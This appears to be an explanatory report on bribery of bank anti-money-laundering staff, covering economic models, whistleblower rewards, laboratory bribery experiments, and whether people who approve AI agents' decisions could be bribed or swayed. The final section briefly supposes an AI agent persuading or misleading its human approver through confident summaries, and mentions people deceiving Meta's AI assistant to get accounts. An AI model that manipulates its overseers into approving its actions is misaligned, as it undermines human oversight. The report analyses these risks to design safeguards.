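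Suppose a crime earns $40,000, prosecution would cost the criminal $100,000, and the chance of catching a corrupt employee is 10%. If every employee has the same job, deterring bribery requires a premium of $400,000 over what they could get elsewhere. The bank could instead give 40% of employees that premium and the rest none. A bribe of just over $40,000 would win over any employee but cost more than the crime earns. A token bribe would lead to prosecution 40% of the time, for an expected cost of $40,000, equal to the crime's earnings. This arrangement lowers the average premium from $400,000 to $160,000. Ortner and Chassang derive the best possible spread of job values, which lowers it to about $93,500.

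Paying people differently at random would strike most employees as unfair, and the paper suggests varying scrutiny instead. A bank could privately tell some staff that it will review their decisions closely. Employees must know how closely the bank is watching them, without the briber knowing. An employee who isn't being watched closely has little reason to tell the briber, because claiming to be watched is a way to ask for a larger bribe.

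Varying scrutiny at random can increase bribe-taking if employees already differ in their honesty. Suppose a particular bribe would tempt 5% of employees under ordinary scrutiny, 20% under light scrutiny and none under heavy scrutiny. Splitting the staff evenly between light and heavy scrutiny would double the share who accept, from 5% to 10%. Unpredictable checks are therefore safest when they are added to existing ones, though this costs more.

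A bank would also struggle to judge the policy by its total number of reports, because fewer reports could mean less crime or more bribery. Ortner and Chassang suggest comparing employees under different levels of scrutiny at the same time. If those under closer scrutiny report more than others with similar customers, some of the others are probably keeping quiet. Moving more staff to that level of scrutiny should then reduce crime.

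### Rewards for whistleblowers

A whistleblower reward is the closest thing in banking to Tirole's *s*. An employee who takes a bribe and stays silent gives up the chance of a reward, so its expected value, *R*, joins the other costs:

*G* > *q*(*W* + *F*) + *m* + *R*.

Congress created a US reward programme for anti-money-laundering tips in 2020 and expanded it in 2022. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed rules for paying tipsters 10–30% of the penalties that the authorities collect. Penalties would generally have to exceed $1 million to qualify for an award, according to Akin Gump's *FinCEN Proposes Rule Implementing Treasury Whistleblower Incentives and Anti-Retaliation Protections* (2026). The money would come from a $300 million revolving fund, according to Subject to Inquiry's *300 Million Reasons to Talk* (2026). FinCEN was already accepting tips, and by October it had issued translations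 of a bulletin seeking tips on Iran-related finance in seven languages to reach people abroad, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Issues Seven Foreign-Language Translations of Iran Whistleblower Bulletin* (2026).

These awards could be far larger than a typical bribe. If TD Bank's entire $1.8 billion penalty to the Justice Department had counted, the minimum award would have been $180 million, 30,000 times what Ayala is known to have taken. For an employee who cared only about money, even a small chance of such an award would outweigh a bribe of a few thousand dollars.

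But *R* is zero for most of the decisions that launderers pay for, because correctly reporting a suspicious customer is an ordinary part of an analyst's job and doesn't normally lead to a fine against the bank. The programme mainly rewards people who reveal that the bank itself broke the law, as Howard Wilkinson did at Danske. It therefore does more to raise *q*, by giving staff a reason to expose corrupt colleagues, than to reward honest analysts. This should particularly help dual control, because a corrupt employee looking for a partner would have to approach someone who might earn more by reporting the offer.

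The proposed rule would also make whistleblowers in certain compliance roles wait 120 days, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Increase Whistleblower Incentives*. The wait may give a bank time to fix a problem its own staff have found, but it also delays the reward for some of the people who know most about suspicious customers.

Paying for every report instead would encourage false ones. Ortner and Chassang point out that if the reward is large enough and false reports are hard to detect, a supervisor will report everyone. An employee could also demand money from innocent customers in return for not reporting them. FinCEN's programme largely avoids these problems by paying only after a successful enforcement action, but that can take years, while a bribe arrives the same week. TD Bank's guilty plea came more than five years after its own staff first traced the Colombian withdrawals.

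In October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced a fraud programme that pays an award up front for tips that lead to criminal charges. It covers certain healthcare offences and fraud against government programmes (Viviani, 2026, *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says*). Prosecutors must still believe the tip, but the whistleblower doesn't have to wait for a penalty. Paying this early in money laundering cases would make *R* more convincing to an employee who has an immediate offer from a launderer.

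Money may not be enough if the employee is afraid. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies a criminal who threatens to retaliate against the only person who could report him. If the authorities act on every report and never without one, the criminal can tell from their response whether that person talked. The authorities can protect the whistleblower by sometimes investigating without a report and sometimes delaying action on one. For a bank, this would mean reviewing some accounts at random, so that a launderer under review could not be sure that anyone at the branch had reported him.

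## Experiments on bribery and on the safeguards against it

Several of the theory's conclusions depend on how people behave when offered a bribe. Dual control, for instance, works far better if two colleagues decide independently than if one follows the other. Economists have tested such points by paying volunteers to play games in which bribery is profitable, and in one case by changing how pollution auditors in India got their work and their pay.

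### How a bribery game works

Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999) designed the game in *An Experimental Bribery Game*, which several later experiments have adapted. One player acts as a firm and the other as a public official. In each round the firm can pay a fee of 2 talers, the game's currency, to offer the official a bribe of 1 to 9 talers. If the official accepts, the experimenters triple the bribe, because the same sum means more to an official than to a firm. The official then chooses between an honest decision and a corrupt one, which helps the firm but costs each of the 16 other players in the room 3 talers.

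| What happens in the round | Firm earns | Official earns | Others lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bribe, honest decision | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Bribe of 6, corrupt decision | 48 | 48 | 48 in total |
| Bribe of 6, honest decision | 28 | 54 | 0 |

As the last row shows, the official earns most by taking the bribe and doing nothing in return, and a firm that has paid a bribe can't go to court. If both players were selfish and thought the whole game through, the firm would never pay a bribe. The official would cheat in the last round, so the firm would offer nothing in that round. The official would then have no reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

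In an experiment at the University of Bonn, 108 people, mostly students, played 30 rounds of a bribery game in fixed pairs. The instructions never mentioned bribery. In a version where corrupt decisions harmed nobody else, players acting as officials made them in 64.5% of rounds. Bribery became more common over the first ten rounds or so, as partners learned to trust each other, and fell only at the very end, when they could no longer expect future favours.

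Adding the harm to other players made almost no difference, with corrupt decisions in 65.0% of rounds. This would be discouraging for banks that rely on teaching staff about the damage laundering does, but the result may not hold more widely. In the one-round game in *The effects of externalities and framing on bribery*, players offered and accepted fewer bribes when the harm to third parties was high. They also offered fewer when the instructions described the situation as corruption, but accepted just as many. The results may differ because conscience matters more for a first bribe than in an established relationship.

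#### A small chance of a large penalty

In a third version of the Bonn game, each bribe an official accepted carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings and be excluded from the remaining rounds. The total risk was only 8.6% even if the official accepted a bribe in all 30 rounds, and a player who cared only about average earnings would have kept bribing. Yet the average offer fell from about 4.5 talers to 2.93, and corrupt decisions fell by about a third, to 43.8% of rounds.

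The penalty worked even though players underestimated the chance of being caught. Afterwards, the experimenters asked them how likely a corrupt pair was to be caught at some point over a given number of rounds, at a given risk per round. In 24 of the 27 usable questionnaires, the guesses were more often too low than too high. Players noticed changes in the risk per round but paid too little attention to the number of rounds.

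Bank employees who take repeated bribes could easily make the same mistake. Oscar Nunez-Flores opened about 63 accounts for launderers at TD Bank. If each account had carried a 1% risk of exposing him (an invented figure), his total risk would have been 47%, but an employee who thinks only about the next account would consider only the 1%. Abbink and colleagues suggest that anti-bribery campaigns should correct this error instead of appealing to conscience. A bank could do this cheaply in its annual training.

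The threat of being reported and punished has to be believable, though. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,506 participants in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when another player, the monitor, could report and punish it. The researchers attribute the fall to players expecting the monitor to expose corruption.

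### Two officials instead of one

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested dual control with 192 participants in Munich. The game resembled the one in Bonn but had ten rounds, bribes of up to 12 units and no risk of getting caught. In some versions one official decided alone, and in others two had to agree.

Pairs of officials were more corrupt than officials acting alone, even though either member of a pair could block a corrupt deal. The two first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they disagreed again, they could exchange text messages for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the honest option took effect. If both officials had decided independently, each at the 25% rate of officials acting alone, about 6% of deals would have been corrupt, or somewhat more because a generous offer tempts both at once.

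| Who decides | Average bribe offered | Share of deals that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 3.2 | 25% |
| Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | 3.6 | 47% |
| Two officials sharing the bribe | 4.2 | 42% |

Bribers seem to have expected that officials who had to share would want more, and they raised their offers accordingly.

Almost all of the increase occurred because the corrupt official usually persuaded the reluctant one. When each official received the full bribe, the two disagreed at first in 32% of deals, and 73% of those disagreements ended in a corrupt decision. When they shared the bribe, 53% of disagreements ended that way. If the reluctant official had never given in, the share of corrupt deals would have been 24% with full bribes and 22% with a shared bribe. Those shares are about the same as with a single official, so adding a second official would still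 have done little to reduce corruption.

Of 132 statements in the messages, 56% were arguments for some strategy of exchanging favours with the briber for profit, while only 12% mentioned the harm to others. When somebody raised the harm, the conversation usually went on to an argument about future profits, and most of these conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

Pairs also bargained better than lone officials. They turned down small bribes and rewarded large ones, which taught the briber to pay more. Schikora estimated that a bribe of 2 units had a 15% chance of buying a corrupt decision from a lone official and a 9% chance with a pair receiving the full amount. For a bribe of 8 units, the chances were 56% with a lone official and 72% with such a pair.

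The Munich experiment does not justify abolishing second signatures at banks. Its officials could veto a deal but could not report each other, whereas a bank employee who proposes a corrupt deal to a colleague risks being reported. The officials also kept the same partner for all ten rounds. The experiment is therefore a reasonable model of two friendly colleagues at one branch who have no fear of detection, but a much weaker model of an approver in another branch whom software picks at random and who never talks to the person making the request.

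It is unclear whether stopping the conversation would be enough. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) compared pairs of bribe-takers who could communicate with pairs who could not, and found that communication had no significant effect on them. This was a student seminar paper, so it deserves less weight than the Munich experiment, but it gives some reason to doubt that the chat alone explains that experiment's result. Officials who cannot talk may still learn from each other's choices.

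Dual control looks somewhat more effective when applied to bribers. In a variant of the Bonn game, two people had to agree before offering a bribe. This requirement made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. The result may interest companies worried about bribery by their own sales staff, but a bank can't impose dual control on launderers.

Software can enforce some limits without involving a second person, so a corrupt employee has no colleague to persuade. For example, it can block the issuing of a 16th card, which TD Bank's software did not do.

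### Rotation and compulsory leave

If bribery depends on trust that builds up over time, rotating officials should make it harder. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested this by repeating the Bonn game with the penalty. The 54 new players met a randomly chosen partner in each round and could not tell who it was. The average bribe fell by 44%, to 1.65 talers. Corrupt decisions fell from 43.3% of rounds to 14.3%. The firm offered nothing in two-thirds of rounds.

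Officials who received a bribe also became less likely to return the favour, since their next bribe would probably come from a different firm. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* reports the same change among officials in both countries. German players acting as firms anticipated it and offered fewer and smaller bribes. In Fisar, Krčál and colleagues' *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (2020), officials had committed themselves to returning the favour, so firms did not risk being cheated. Rotation did not change the proportion of firms that offered bribes in that experiment, but officials accepted fewer of them. Support for rotation therefore comes from more than one laboratory, though its effect on bribers is less consistent than its effect on officials.

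Rotation in a bank is usually a much weaker version of this. An employee who changes jobs every few years has plenty of time to build a relationship with a launderer, and can maintain it after moving. Leonardo Ayala ordered cards in Florida for an account in New Jersey after getting an email, so moving him to another branch might have changed very little. To be effective, rotation has to stop the employee from acting for the same customers.

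Alert review comes closer to the experiment. If software sends each new alert to a random analyst, the launderer faces a stranger almost every time, and the bank doesn't have to move anyone. Abbink's game leaves out the drawbacks of rotation, such as training and the loss of experience. With random assignment, an analyst who has never seen a customer before would still need longer to understand the account and may miss a gradual change, but this should be less of a burden than retraining people for new jobs.

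Many banks also require staff in sensitive posts to take an unbroken period of leave each year, often two weeks. The purpose is different from that of rotation. A colleague has to do the absent employee's work and may find something wrong, but the leave doesn't end a corrupt relationship, because the launderer can wait. Mandatory leave should work best against embezzlement that needs daily attention to stay hidden, and less well against a false account, which needs no attention from the employee once it is open unless the card stops working.

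None of these experiments tests compulsory leave. The case for it rests on custom and on the reasoning above. That reasoning also implies that leave is useless if nobody else does the employee's work in the meantime or if the employee can log in from home.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could cause serious pollution had to submit an environmental audit each year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking the measurements properly, and auditors were apparently making up some of their readings.

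Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the system at about half of 473 plants, which they selected at random. The experiment lasted two years and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover an honest audit with a modest profit.
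- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees an audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

At plants that stayed under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of readings for airborne particles as above the legal limit, but repeat measurements showed 59% above it. Auditors placed 73% of their readings just under the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

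The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%. Plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest ones cut their pollution the most. Some audit firms worked under the old and new systems at the same time, and the same firm still reported higher pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some repeat measurements. Some evidence, though not from random assignment, suggests that linking auditors' pay to accuracy had a separate benefit in the second year.

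#### What could work for alert reviewers

Random assignment is the easiest safeguard for a bank to adopt, because software can do it. Central payment would add little for alert analysts, whom the bank already pays, not the customer. It is more relevant to staff like Danske's relationship managers in Estonia, who checked the clients that made their unit profitable.

Independent re-checking is promising but expensive. Suppose an analyst clears five alerts for a launderer in a year. If colleagues review a random 20% of all cleared alerts, they have a 67% chance of seeing at least one of the five. With a 2% sample, the chance is about 10%. A bank with 1,000 alerts a day would need another 12 to 19 analysts to repeat a fifth of its first reviews.

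The larger difficulty is that suspicion can't be measured the way pollution can. When an engineer found twice as much dust as the auditor had reported, that was evidence against the auditor's report. When a second analyst disagrees with the first about an alert, either could be right. Re-checks at a bank would therefore have to look for patterns, such as an analyst whose decisions colleagues overturn far more often for one group of related accounts than for other accounts. Paying analysts for agreeing with the second reviewer could also encourage both to give the safe answer.

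### Are bankers less honest than other people?

Most of the laboratory games used students, and bank staff may behave differently. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss coins in private and report the results, knowing that some results paid money. Nobody could tell whether a particular person was lying, but a group that reported more winning tosses than chance would explain must have included some cheats.

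Before the tosses, Cohn and colleagues reminded a randomly chosen part of the group of their profession. Those employees cheated more than the others, who showed no significant cheating. This suggests that the problem was the culture of their work and not the kind of people who go into banking. The researchers found no such effect among students or employees in other industries. They also tested 80 people from other financial institutions, who did not behave significantly differently from the first group, according to the South China Morning Post.

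A later attempt to repeat the experiment, *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019), did not reproduce the result. The researchers tested 148 employees of a bank in the Middle East and 620 of a bank in Asia, and neither group was significantly dishonest after a reminder of its work, Inverse reports. But only these two of the 27 institutions they approached agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. None of the 14 investment banks among the 27 took part. A bank that suspects its staff would do badly has a reason to refuse, so the later study doesn't show that the original result was wrong.

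The two studies give little reason to treat bankers as unusually corruptible or to assume that one bank's culture is like another's. A coin toss measures willingness to tell a small, profitable lie, which is only part of what a launderer needs from an employee. It also involves no briber, no victim and no risk of prison.

### When software shares the decision

Köbis and colleagues found in 2025 that people cheat more when they instruct an AI to act for them, possibly because giving an instruction feels less like lying than telling the lie oneself. If this is also true in banks, it would matter most for people who set the rules. A manager who tells software to produce fewer alerts may feel less responsible for what gets through than an analyst who personally clears a suspicious customer.

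That research concerns people cheating for their own benefit, not people taking bribes. In the bribery games above, a human official makes every decision without any software involved. These games can show whether a safeguard changes how officials respond to an offer, but not whether automating part of the work makes the remaining officials more attractive to bribe. A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Some bribers would face several human officials in a row, and others would face software and one official who could overrule it. The experimenters would compare how often bribers made offers, how much they paid and whom they paid.

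### Small stakes and a large choice of employees

The laboratory players risked very little. In the Bonn game, a successful bribe of 6 talers earned the official an extra 12 talers, or about 18 euro cents. The worst penalty was losing the session's earnings, which averaged about €17. Ayala, by contrast, risked prison for a little over $6,000. The percentage of students who took bribes therefore does not show how many bank employees would.

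Comparisons between two versions of the same game are more useful because both versions have the same stakes. They provide fairly good evidence for rotating staff and some evidence against relying on a second signature from a close colleague. The evidence for the Gujarat package is stronger than for either of these conclusions, because the package changed the behavior of professionals with real fees at stake.

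Laboratory players would also, even with higher stakes, have to deal with whichever partner the experimenters provide, whereas a launderer can keep looking. In the earlier example of 1,100 branches where 1% of the key employees are corruptible, a safeguard that reduced corruption by two-thirds, as rotation did in Bonn, would cut the expected number of corruptible employees from 11 to about four, but the chance of at least one would still be 97%. A launderer who can choose the branch needs only one, so a bank gains more from controlling who handles a request than from making the average employee somewhat harder to bribe.

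## Whether the pattern carries over to people who approve AI actions

Some banks now use AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to do the early work on an alert before a person approves the result. No public case involves anyone bribing such an approver, so we can only judge whether approvers of AI actions will attract bribes by comparing them with the bank employees and online-service staff who have taken bribes. AML work is the best place to start the comparison because the people offering bribes would be the same launderers who have bribed bank employees.

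### What AI agents do in AML work

In May 2026 FIS, a company that runs core computer systems for banks, announced an agent for investigating financial crime, which it built with the AI company Anthropic using Anthropic's Claude model. When a case opens, the agent gathers evidence from the bank's systems, compares the activity with known laundering patterns, and brings the riskiest cases to an investigator. FIS (2026) expected it to cut investigations "from hours to minutes". Anthropic's head of financial services said that "every decision stays with the investigator". BMO and Amalgamated Bank were to be among the first users, and by October FIS was offering the agent to all US banks, according to FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026).

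FIS promised fewer false alarms and better-written reports, but the three measures it listed for evaluating the agent were cost per case, low-value manual work, and review time. None of these would show whether the agent and its investigators were missing more laundering than before.

FNBO, a bank in Omaha, also uses AI agents to research fraud, sanctions and money laundering alerts, and says they have halved the time this takes (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). An undated Chartis Research survey found that over 20% of banks had AI fully in use in AML transaction monitoring, and that 84% of respondents planned to spend more on agents over the next two to three years. The 20% includes older kinds of machine learning, so the share using agents is probably smaller.

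Software vendors disagree about how much to leave to people. NICE Actimize's *A Step by Step Look at How Agentic AI Increases AML Investigation* (2026) describes a process in which an analyst decides what to do about the alert, AI fills in the suspicious activity report (SAR), and a person checks the report and authorises its filing. Unit21's *Agentic AI for AML compliance* describes agents that handle first-level alerts alone and leave escalations, unusual cases and final decisions to analysts. Both documents are sales material, so they are better evidence of what banks can buy than of how banks operate.

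If an analyst signs off on every alert, a launderer has reason to bribe the analyst. If the AI agent clears most alerts alone, no approver sees those cases, so the people worth bribing are those who decide escalated cases or write the agent's instructions.

### Which decisions the law leaves to people

European law is more specific than American law about what a person must do. The European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), part of its new AML regulation, lets banks base decisions on AI but requires "meaningful human intervention" when they decide to take on, keep or refuse a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to increase or reduce the checks on a customer. The list does not mention clearing alerts, and the wording leaves open whether clearing a serious alert counts as a decision to keep the customer.

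The EU's anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA (2026), consulted until September 3 on guidelines for monitoring customers. Its draft allows AI with "effective human oversight, where needed", according to the compliance vendor Zyphe. The words "where needed" could give banks considerable discretion over when to use human oversight.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers a wider range of work and requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them. Meelo's *Automated decision KYC article 22*, a vendor's guide, explains that the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and intervene or stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

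The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness but not monitoring payments for money laundering. Article 14 therefore seems unlikely to apply to an agent that only reviews AML alerts, but it should apply to one that scores people for loans.

These duties were to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

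| Rule | What it asks of people | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AML regulation, Article 76 | Meaningful intervention in decisions about customers and one-off transactions | Most of the regulation applies from July 10, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to understand, override and stop high-risk systems | Applies from December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in products |
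| AMLA's draft guidelines | Effective oversight of AI monitoring "where needed" | Consultation closed in September |
| FinCEN's proposed programme rule | A US-based officer responsible for daily compliance | Still a proposal in late October |

The first date comes from Shufti's *EU AMLR*, a guide for companies.

In the United States, FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on its April proposal contains no requirement for a person to approve what AI does with an alert. Under the proposal, FinCEN would count a bank's effective use of AI in its favour when considering enforcement, and would generally act only against a significant or systemic failure to run its anti-money-laundering programme. The Federal Reserve proposed much the same in July, contrasting such failures with "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones, according to Morrison Foerster. A bank could argue that one bribed approver was an isolated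 failure, so it has less reason to look for bribed approvers.

In a June letter from the House Financial Services Committee (2026), its chairman, French Hill, and the subcommittee chairman Warren Davidson complained that regulators had held back AI by requiring "parallel processes". They asked FinCEN to let banks use AI throughout their AML programmes. Running an old process beside a new one cancels much of the saving, but comparing the two is a good way to find out whether an AI agent, or the person approving its work, is letting the wrong cases through.

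### Why approvers could attract bribes

AI agents could leave a bank with far fewer people deciding alerts. A bank with 1,000 alerts a day now needs roughly 60 to 95 analysts for first reviews. If an agent cut the human part of each review to five minutes, an invented figure in line with FIS's promise, about ten people could do the work, each deciding nearly 100 alerts a day and about 21,000 a year.

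A launderer would have fewer people to approach, but each would see about a tenth of the bank's alerts instead of 1% to 2%. The bribes would also be harder to notice, because a few corrupt clearances would sit among 21,000 decisions a year instead of two or three thousand.

Small banks may depend on even fewer people. Thomson Reuters reports that the average community bank files less than one SAR a week, while the largest banks file more than 500 a day. One compliance officer at a community bank could plausibly approve everything, especially if an AI agent does the research that a colleague used to do.

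A heavy workload gives a corrupt approver an excuse for bad approvals. In many large banks, AML teams review thousands of alerts every working day, according to Deloitte's *Agentic AI in banking*. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are beginning to worry that bored staff miss the mistakes of AI that is usually right. If honest approvers often sign without reading, a manager who finds a bad approval has little reason to suspect a bribe. But if an approver agrees with nearly everything the agent recommends, a launderer has no need to bribe them once the agent has recommended clearing the case.

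Each approval is likely to become more valuable as agents take on other work. FIS plans agents for credit decisions and for taking on new customers, and in both cases it is easy to identify who gains from an approval. Borrowers were bribing loan officers long before AI, and the title of the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction on bank bribery still refers to gifts for procuring loans. An approver could also sign off on a change to the agent's instructions that affects thousands of customers at once, which would be worth more than the approval of any single loan.

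The legal standard for oversight also makes approvers more valuable to bribers. According to Meelo, human intervention counts as real only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision, and a briber needs someone with that same authority. Removing it would make bribing the approver pointless, but the organisation would also lose the benefit of having one.

### Why approvers may be harder to bribe than bank staff

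An AI agent creates evidence that a bank that reviews cases by hand doesn't have. FIS says its platform records every decision and links each of the agent's conclusions to the underlying data. If the agent recommends escalating a case and the approver clears it, the disagreement is on record.

If the agent recommends escalating 100 of a day's 1,000 alerts and approvers overrule five of those recommendations, a colleague could investigate all five from scratch in two and a half to four hours. That is far less work than repeating a fifth of all first reviews or running the full parallel process that Hill and Davidson object to.

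Because this check depends on overrides being rare, honest approvers may stop correcting the agent's mistakes if they believe that overruling it brings suspicion on them. The bank would have to treat a second review as routine and judge approvers by patterns, such as repeated overrides for one group of related accounts.

Assigning alerts to approvers at random should work well at a large bank. With ten approvers, a launderer who has bribed one of them has a one in ten chance of getting that person for any given alert. If the launderer's account raises five alerts, the chance that all five go to the bribed approver is 1 in 100,000. These odds don't hold if approvers can pick their own cases, as Amazon's bribed staff apparently could, and random assignment doesn't help a bank with a single approver.

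Many approvals are also worth almost nothing to an outsider. When an agent asks permission to reorganise files, run a test or use more computing power, the briber's gain *G* in the bribery condition is close to zero, so a criminal has no reason to pay for the answer. The analogy applies mainly to approvals that give a third party something valuable, such as a payment, an account, a loan or the lifting of a ban. An organisation could save money by reserving random assignment and second reviews for these approvals.

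Software might make a better partner than a colleague under dual control. In Schikora's experiment, reluctant officials often gave in to their corrupt partners. If a payment needs approval from both an AI agent and a person, the briber has to deceive the agent as well as bribe the person. But the second approval adds little protection if both rely on the same false information.

### Guarding the facts as well as the approval

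Most of the bribed employees at TD Bank supplied false information, such as a nominee's name in place of the real owner's. An agent that gathers evidence from the bank's systems would find the nominee's name, treat it as the owner's and link its conclusion to that record. An auditor could use the link to see where the name came from, but not whether it was the real owner's.

Suppose that, with accurate files, an agent stops 90 of every 100 launderers who apply for an account, and an honest approver stops five of the other ten. The remaining five get through. If a bribed employee has entered a believable false owner and business for all 100, the agent and the approver might pass every one, even though nobody has bribed the approver. Paying the approver more or monitoring approvals more closely would make no difference.

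The accuracy of these entries is especially important under European law because Article 76 limits the data such AI systems may process to what the bank has obtained through its customer checks. Those checks include verifying identity, so the data should be reliable if the staff who collect it are honest.

A bank could record who entered each fact and confirm important details with the customer through a separate channel. It could also have an agent look for patterns by employee as well as by customer. One employee registering dozens of accounts at a single address, as Gerardo Aquino did at TD Bank, would stand out. Software can easily compare all the accounts each employee has opened, which is tedious for people. This check may be a better defence against bribery than having the same agent clear alerts faster.

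Approvers in other fields have a similar problem, because they often see an agent's summary of documents supplied by an outsider. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success in AML work increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust machine-generated findings. An approver can hardly do that without the original documents and time to read them.

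### Who would do the paying

The best-supported possibility is that an outside criminal would bribe the approver. Launderers paid branch staff at TD Bank, and consultants paid Amazon staff to reinstate sellers. The same kinds of people would have the same reasons to pay whoever approves an AI agent's decisions on accounts, payments or suspensions. With only ten approvers to choose from, they would probably have to pay much more than the launderers paid at TD Bank.

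Colleagues may be harder to guard against because they seldom need to pay cash to influence an approver. A salesperson whose bonus depends on a client can offer a favour, appeal to friendship or complain to the approver's manager. At Danske's Estonian branch, the head of the unit that brought in clients sat on the committee that approved them. A rule against gifts wouldn't have addressed that conflict of interest. Choosing the approver at random from another department would help more, as long as the salesperson can't find out who it is.

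The third possibility is an AI system that tries to get approval for its own actions. There is no public evidence of an AI system bribing the person who approves its work. Galletti (2026) argues in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent can create weaknesses in a bank by taking an unexpected action to achieve the goal it was given. This is an opinion about side effects, not evidence that agents influence their approvers.

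There is better evidence that AI can persuade people. In experiments, conversational AI has changed people's minds more effectively than human debaters did.

The usual defences against bribery do little against persuasion, because a bribed approver knows the action is wrong while a persuaded one believes it is right. A persuaded approver has no moral reluctance to overcome and no reason to fear detection, and offering staff fake bribes would not identify who is easily persuaded. It is more useful to give the approver evidence the agent did not select, or to have somebody else argue for refusal.

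Such experiments are only indirect evidence about approvers. The answer to a debate question is often a matter of opinion, while an approver usually has a written standard to apply and records to check. A trained approver might therefore be harder to persuade than a member of the public, though one who decides nearly 100 cases a day has little time to check a well-written argument. In AML work, the agent already writes much of the file that the approver reads. A confident summary can lead the approver to approve an action that the evidence doesn't justify, even if the agent isn't pursuing a goal of its own.

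### Removing the approver

If people can be bribed, one solution is to leave the decision to software. Software can't be bribed with gift cards or threatened, as the Danish savings-bank adviser was by his brother. This may well be the right choice for small, routine decisions. If a bank lets an AI agent clear low-risk alerts and regularly tests a sample, it loses little when the agent clears one wrongly.

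A launderer who cannot bribe anyone can still try to deceive the software, as people did to obtain Instagram accounts from Meta's AI assistant. A successful deception can spread faster than a bribe, because anyone who learns the trick can use it until the company fixes the flaw. A bribed approver has to be paid and can handle only a limited number of cases.

Managers can also give the software bad settings, as they did at U.S. Bank and TD Bank. Telling an AI agent to escalate fewer cases could do the same damage and would save money immediately.

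Outside checks on such decisions may become weaker in the United States. FinCEN says it shares the industry's concerns about applying model risk management, the principles banks use to test and control their models, to AML programmes. It proposes to keep independent testing but to tell auditors not to replace the bank's judgement with their own. This could spare banks a lot of pointless paperwork, but it could also make it harder for an auditor to object when managers have told an AI agent to be too lenient.

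Removing people also removes those who might object. Branch staff at TD Bank kept referring suspicious customers even after managers made clear they didn't want the referrals, and Howard Wilkinson reported what he had found at Danske. Both banks mostly ignored the warnings, but investigators could later use them to show what managers had known. An AI agent can also raise warnings, but normally only through channels that the same managers control.

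One compromise is to let a person stop an agent's action but not release one that the software has blocked. A launderer could then bribe that person only not to intervene, and would still have to get past the software. But some blocks will be mistakes, and honest customers need someone who can lift them. Outsiders have the most reason to bribe whoever holds that power, so lifting a block is the best step at which to require a second approver, chosen at random and working from the original documents.
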